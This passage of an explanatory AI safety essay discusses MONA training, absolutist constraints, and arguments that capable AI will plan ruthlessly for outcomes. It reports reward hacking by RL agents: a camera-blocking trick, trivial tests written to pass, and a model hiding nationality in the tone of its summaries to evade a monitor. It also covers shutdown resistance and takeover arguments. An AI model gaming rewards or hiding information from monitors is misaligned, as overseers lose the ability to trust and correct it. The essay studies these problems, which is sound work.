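$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

while MONA favours the action with the highest

$$r_t + A_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward and *γ* is the discount factor. $A_t$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what the step leads to. Later rewards don't affect how training treats the current step, so the agent has an incentive to learn only those long-term plans that look sensible to the overseer.

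In a test called Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid has to push a box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the run when it sees a box go in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. There are two boxes, and the agent can get both in if it blocks the camera's view with one of them. Suppose the honest solution takes 10 steps and the trick takes 30. The rewards are then 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and 2 − 0.30 = 1.70, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the trick. Under MONA, the step that blocks the camera brings the 0.01 penalty and no immediate reward. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as pushing a box in front of a camera doesn't look like progress.

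*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from data that the DeepMind team released for a neural-network version of this test. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent used the trick in 91.5% of runs and did what its designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had two steps each. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were correct, but was not told to check that they covered the whole task. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests. For example, it might test a counting program only on an empty list, where the answer is zero, and then write a program that always returns zero. Its measured reward was high, but its programs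 did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

In the remaining test, the model decided on loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time.

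Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that scored better than is possible without knowing the nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing. The model had hidden the nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, one applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application described her as Welsh, but stressed how little she had left over when it described her as English. Switching applicants' nationalities, with everything else the same, greatly reduced this model's performance. The switch had no effect on the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without the information.

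Both methods used the same rewards in these tests, so the difference came from whether training let later rewards affect earlier steps. The results are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive for tricks that take several steps. MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test, or flattering the user.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. One variant of the loan test replaced the overseer's opinion of each summary with the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The trick came back, because the model learned to write in a tone that swayed the copy. An overseer therefore has to predict what a step will lead to and judge whether that would be good, so MONA moves the difficulties of prediction and valuing outcomes from the agent to the overseer. MONA can also help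 with the third difficulty, dangerous trial and error, because the overseer can score a proposed step before anyone carries it out.

This makes the overseer's foresight very important. *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview with one of MONA's designers, discusses this problem. Suppose an agent proposes to set up a company. An overseer with little foresight sees no point in it and doesn't approve. One with excellent foresight sees that the company will make money by fraud, and doesn't approve either. But an overseer who foresees the profit and not the fraud will approve, and the agent learns to commit fraud even though its training is short-sighted. Lindner accepted that this could happen but thought such partial foresight unlikely. It seems fairly common in business, where people regularly invest in schemes when they understand the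 expected returns better than how the schemes will produce them.

MONA also lowers performance when the reward is right. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move hard or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it. The loss may be smaller than this suggests. Filan points out that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and people can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had. He suggests training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it surpasses the amateur. That would be more informative than the three tests above, in which the measured reward was wrong and MONA lost nothing of value by ignoring part of it.

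A human overseer can't score millions of steps, so a practical version needs a model as overseer. In Heath's best run with a learned overseer, the agent never used the camera trick but did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low success rate may only show that training was too short. Short training also makes the absence of tricks weak evidence, because an agent that has learned very little won't have learned the trick either. The DeepMind team doesn't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose tricks people can mostly still detect and correct.

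### Rules that outrank results

A designer can also forbid certain actions, whatever good they might do. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) gives a reason that should appeal even to people who think only results matter. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that an AI will ever be right to kill millions of people, and a one in a thousand chance that a malfunction will lead it to try. If it does try, it is about a million times more likely to be malfunctioning than to be right. The expected loss from a ban is therefore close to zero, and the ban guards against errors in both the AI's predictions and its values.

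Bans also keep an exploring agent from trying a forbidden action even once, which matters when nobody can undo the result. If an agent obeys a ban on interfering with its off switch, it can prefer to keep running without resisting shutdown. Designers who rely on outcomes alone have to balance the values of running and being shut down exactly, so that the agent doesn't care whether somebody presses the switch.

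A ban on killing is difficult to specify because nearly every action has some chance of killing someone. If the ban covers only actions that are certain to kill, the agent may take enormous risks with people's lives, but a ban on any risk of death would rule out ordinary actions such as driving to the supermarket.

Barrington proposes to give each violation a weight, multiply the weight by the violation's probability, and round the result to the nearest multiple of some number *n*. The agent compares these rounded figures first and uses expected value only to break ties. Suppose one death has a weight of 1 and *n* is 0.001. For a drive with a one in ten million chance of killing somebody, the figure rounds to 0, so the agent may make the trip. For a 1% chance, the figure stays at 0.01, so the agent won't take the risk for any benefit if a safer option has a lower rounded figure. For a one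 in ten million chance of killing a billion people, the figure is 100, so the agent avoids that too.

Small risks can still add up. If an agent takes 10,000 actions that each have a 0.04% chance of killing someone, the same *n* rounds each risk to 0, but together the actions would kill about four people. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent uses up its allowance of risk. The designer then has to decide how large the allowance is and when a new one begins.

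Rounding also leads to odd choices. In one of Barrington's examples, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. Here *n* is large enough that a 1% risk of killing rounds to 0.

| | Chamber 1 is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ronnie pulls the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Ronnie doesn't pull it | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

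If Ronnie knew that chamber 1 was loaded, the ban on killing would forbid him to pull the trigger. If he knew it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But as long as he doesn't know, he should pull, because the risk rounds to 0 and pulling might save many people. Barrington accepts this, since an agent with duties isn't trying only to get the best results. But Ronnie then has a reason not to look in the chambers. An agent with such a rule could have a reason to avoid information, which is a bad trait in a machine people want to keep safe.

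An agent that is banned from killing still has to predict outcomes, because it must estimate the chance that an action will cause a death to know whether the ban applies. A ban on a recognisable action, such as running a delete command, needs no prediction and is quick to check, at least while the rules stay simple. But an agent that is banned from deleting a file can still destroy its contents by overwriting it.

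Barnett and Gillen (2024) call such rules shallow constraints in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*. For example, a system forbidden to say anything false can still mislead people with carefully chosen truths. A deeper rule would forbid it to make people's beliefs less accurate, but that rule is about outcomes, so the system would again have to predict them. Rules that are simpler to apply are therefore easier to get around. Barrington also suggests a separate module that vetoes forbidden actions, but the Road Runner agent described earlier found a corner of the screen where its veto network failed.

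### Do new achievements require a search over outcomes?

All these methods work best when people already know how to do a task, or can at least recognise a good step. Barnett and Gillen focus on tasks on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, and argue that a system that can do them will behave roughly like a consequentialist agent.

1. Nobody knows which actions will cure cancer, so people can only describe the task by its outcome. A cake is different, because a recipe can list every step.
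2. The work will run into many obstacles that nobody can foresee. The Manhattan Project's scientists, for instance, had to invent new methods of calculation along the way.
3. A designer can't store a response to every obstacle in advance, so the system has to work out responses as it goes.
4. The successful responses may have nothing in common except that they lead to the desired outcome. A system that reliably finds them must therefore be selecting for that outcome.

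The third step is clearly right, because obstacles can combine in a great many ways. The fourth is less certain. A system could propose one experiment at a time and let an overseer approve those that seem informative, without itself judging anything by whether it leads to a cure. The overseer would still consider where each experiment might lead, so a person would do part of the search over outcomes. Barnett and Gillen reply that research would then go little faster than people can understand it. This is probably true of the hardest parts, but it makes their claim one about speed. People could still do new science with such a system, though they might lose to competitors who don't wait for approval.

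The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by elimination in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. An AI that builds innovative companies or new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that succeed. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice, imitation of people and search over outcomes. If language models keep getting their abilities from imitation, he argues, they will never go far beyond what people have written, and somebody will eventually build a superintelligence in another way. If they do go far beyond it, somebody must have added a powerful search over outcomes. In both cases, he concludes, the superintelligence will be a consequentialist agent, and by default a ruthless one.

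In the comments, Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. To match humanity's unaided progress from the Stone Age to modern science, the models would need a way to choose which of their new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up. Byrnes thinks that only selection by results can prevent this, and that over the centuries such selection would replace whatever the models had learned from people.

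A commenter answered that human inventors also select ideas by results, and most aren't ruthless, because they have social instincts. A system might learn to imitate the whole process of inventing, including the restraint. Byrnes doubts that current models can. He thinks they can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a new subject, but can't learn in general how a person gets from the first state of knowledge to the second.

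The thought experiment makes a good case that progress without outside help needs some test of results. It doesn't show that the test has to be ruthless, or that the individual models must be consequentialist agents. In mathematics, a proof checker could select the ideas while the models only propose them. Levent Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier with Claude, and a computer checked it step by step. This shows that a system which began as an imitator can help to produce something no person had managed. But companies also train such models with reinforcement learning on results, so this success doesn't show whether imitation would have been enough.

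Yudkowsky has argued that imitation doesn't avoid planning. People plan, so a system that predicts their actions accurately must also be able to plan, and it might then plan for ends of its own. Cohen and Hutter reply that the system only needs to reproduce human planning, which is a bit lazy and far from optimal. They also distinguish working out a plan from carrying it out, since a program can work out which emails someone would send to order computers without ordering any.

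This is a good answer to the fear that a planner inside the system will take over. But if a designer connects the imitator to an email account and has it act as a person would, it will order the computers. The system then chooses actions by their expected results, as the people it imitates do. The designer has avoided rewards and trial and error in training, but the trained system may still plan, using a world model that can be wrong.

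### Goals that come with the task

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* questions a different part of the argument, the assumption that an AI system will want the same outcomes in every situation and keep wanting them after its task is over. The usual stories of AI takeover depend on this assumption. The essay does expect future AI systems to have goals in a weaker sense. Suppose a rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it. If we put it six steps away and it walks six steps, it makes sense to say that the rat has a goal.

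A system can plan flexibly without having such fixed wants. If a user asks it to make sure they get to a meeting next Thursday, it may set reminders and rearrange other appointments. If someone else gives it a research question, it works on that instead. Its goals come from the request, and only its disposition to do what people ask, within certain standards, stays the same. The essay points out that it's always possible to invent a utility function that fits such behaviour, but that doesn't mean the system contains one and acts on it.

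Expected-utility theory doesn't rule out such a system either. *U* can depend on how an agent gets a result as well as on the result. A courier can value a delivery at 10 if it involved no speeding and at 0 if it did, and still choose consistently. An agent's *U* can also be narrow. A strong chess program's *U* depends only on the game, and the program considers only legal moves, yet it plays far better than any person.

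These points weaken the step from "plans for outcomes" to "wants to take over the world". They do little to weaken Barnett and Gillen's claim that hard tasks require planning for outcomes, and Barnett and Gillen also say that constraints on behaviour are possible. The system that looks after the meeting is still a consequentialist agent in the sense used here while the task lasts. It has to predict whether the user will see a reminder and determine whether the meeting matters more than the appointment it moves. The main disagreement is whether limits on goals and methods will hold when a capable system searches hard for ways to succeed, and no argument from decision theory can settle that.

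### What current agents learn from each stage

Current language-model agents are trained with a combination of methods. Pretraining on text is mostly imitation. Companies then usually train the model on people's ratings of its answers. *Where do you get your capabilities from* points out that these raters generally read an answer and predict whether its advice would help or harm, rather than following the advice to see what happens. This stage is therefore closer to approval than to learning from outcomes. Written principles add something like rules. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results selects behavior by its outcomes.

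In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) estimates that 99% of the explanation for a current model's skilful behaviour is that people would do something similar. He illustrates this with made-up probabilities of producing a correct proof of a difficult theorem.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | $10^{-50}$ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on ratings | 1% |
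| After reinforcement learning on checkable results | 30% |

Pretraining multiplies the chance of success by $10^{47}$, and everything afterwards multiplies it by only 300, so pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement when counted in powers of ten. But a user would notice the later improvement far more, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the successful attempt. The chance before pretraining also depends heavily on the proof's length, since random text is less likely to match a longer proof. Such a percentage is therefore a poor measure of how much each stage contributes to an agent's behaviour.

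Experiments on small models give better evidence. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved 23.5% of them on average in a single random attempt, and all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, so reinforcement learning had mainly made existing successes more frequent. However, 64 attempts make the test easy to pass. A model with only a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once, and some of the correct answers may be lucky. The study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

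How good the model is before reinforcement learning also affects how much it gains from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then on written-out reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models that predicted the human games better after pretraining tended to solve puzzles better at the end. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

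*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and argues that later training cannot bring out an ability the model did not acquire in pretraining. This is wrong as a general claim, because AlphaZero learned chess by reinforcement learning with no pretraining. It may be roughly true for the amounts of reinforcement learning that language models have had in such studies.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) explains why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. In its experiments, reinforcement learning let models solve problems they couldn't solve before, even with 128 attempts per problem, but only if pretraining had left room for improvement on the task and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Many studies found few new abilities because they used ordinary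 mathematics and programming problems, which pretraining covers well.

AI companies don't seem to have published comparable figures for their strongest agents, which get far more reinforcement learning than these small models. The balance between imitation and reinforcement learning matters for safety because Cohen and Hutter's argument covers only what a system learns by imitation. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, whether or not a decent person would do it. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning is already making models more inclined to lie and cheat, and that people should worry more if companies scale it up.
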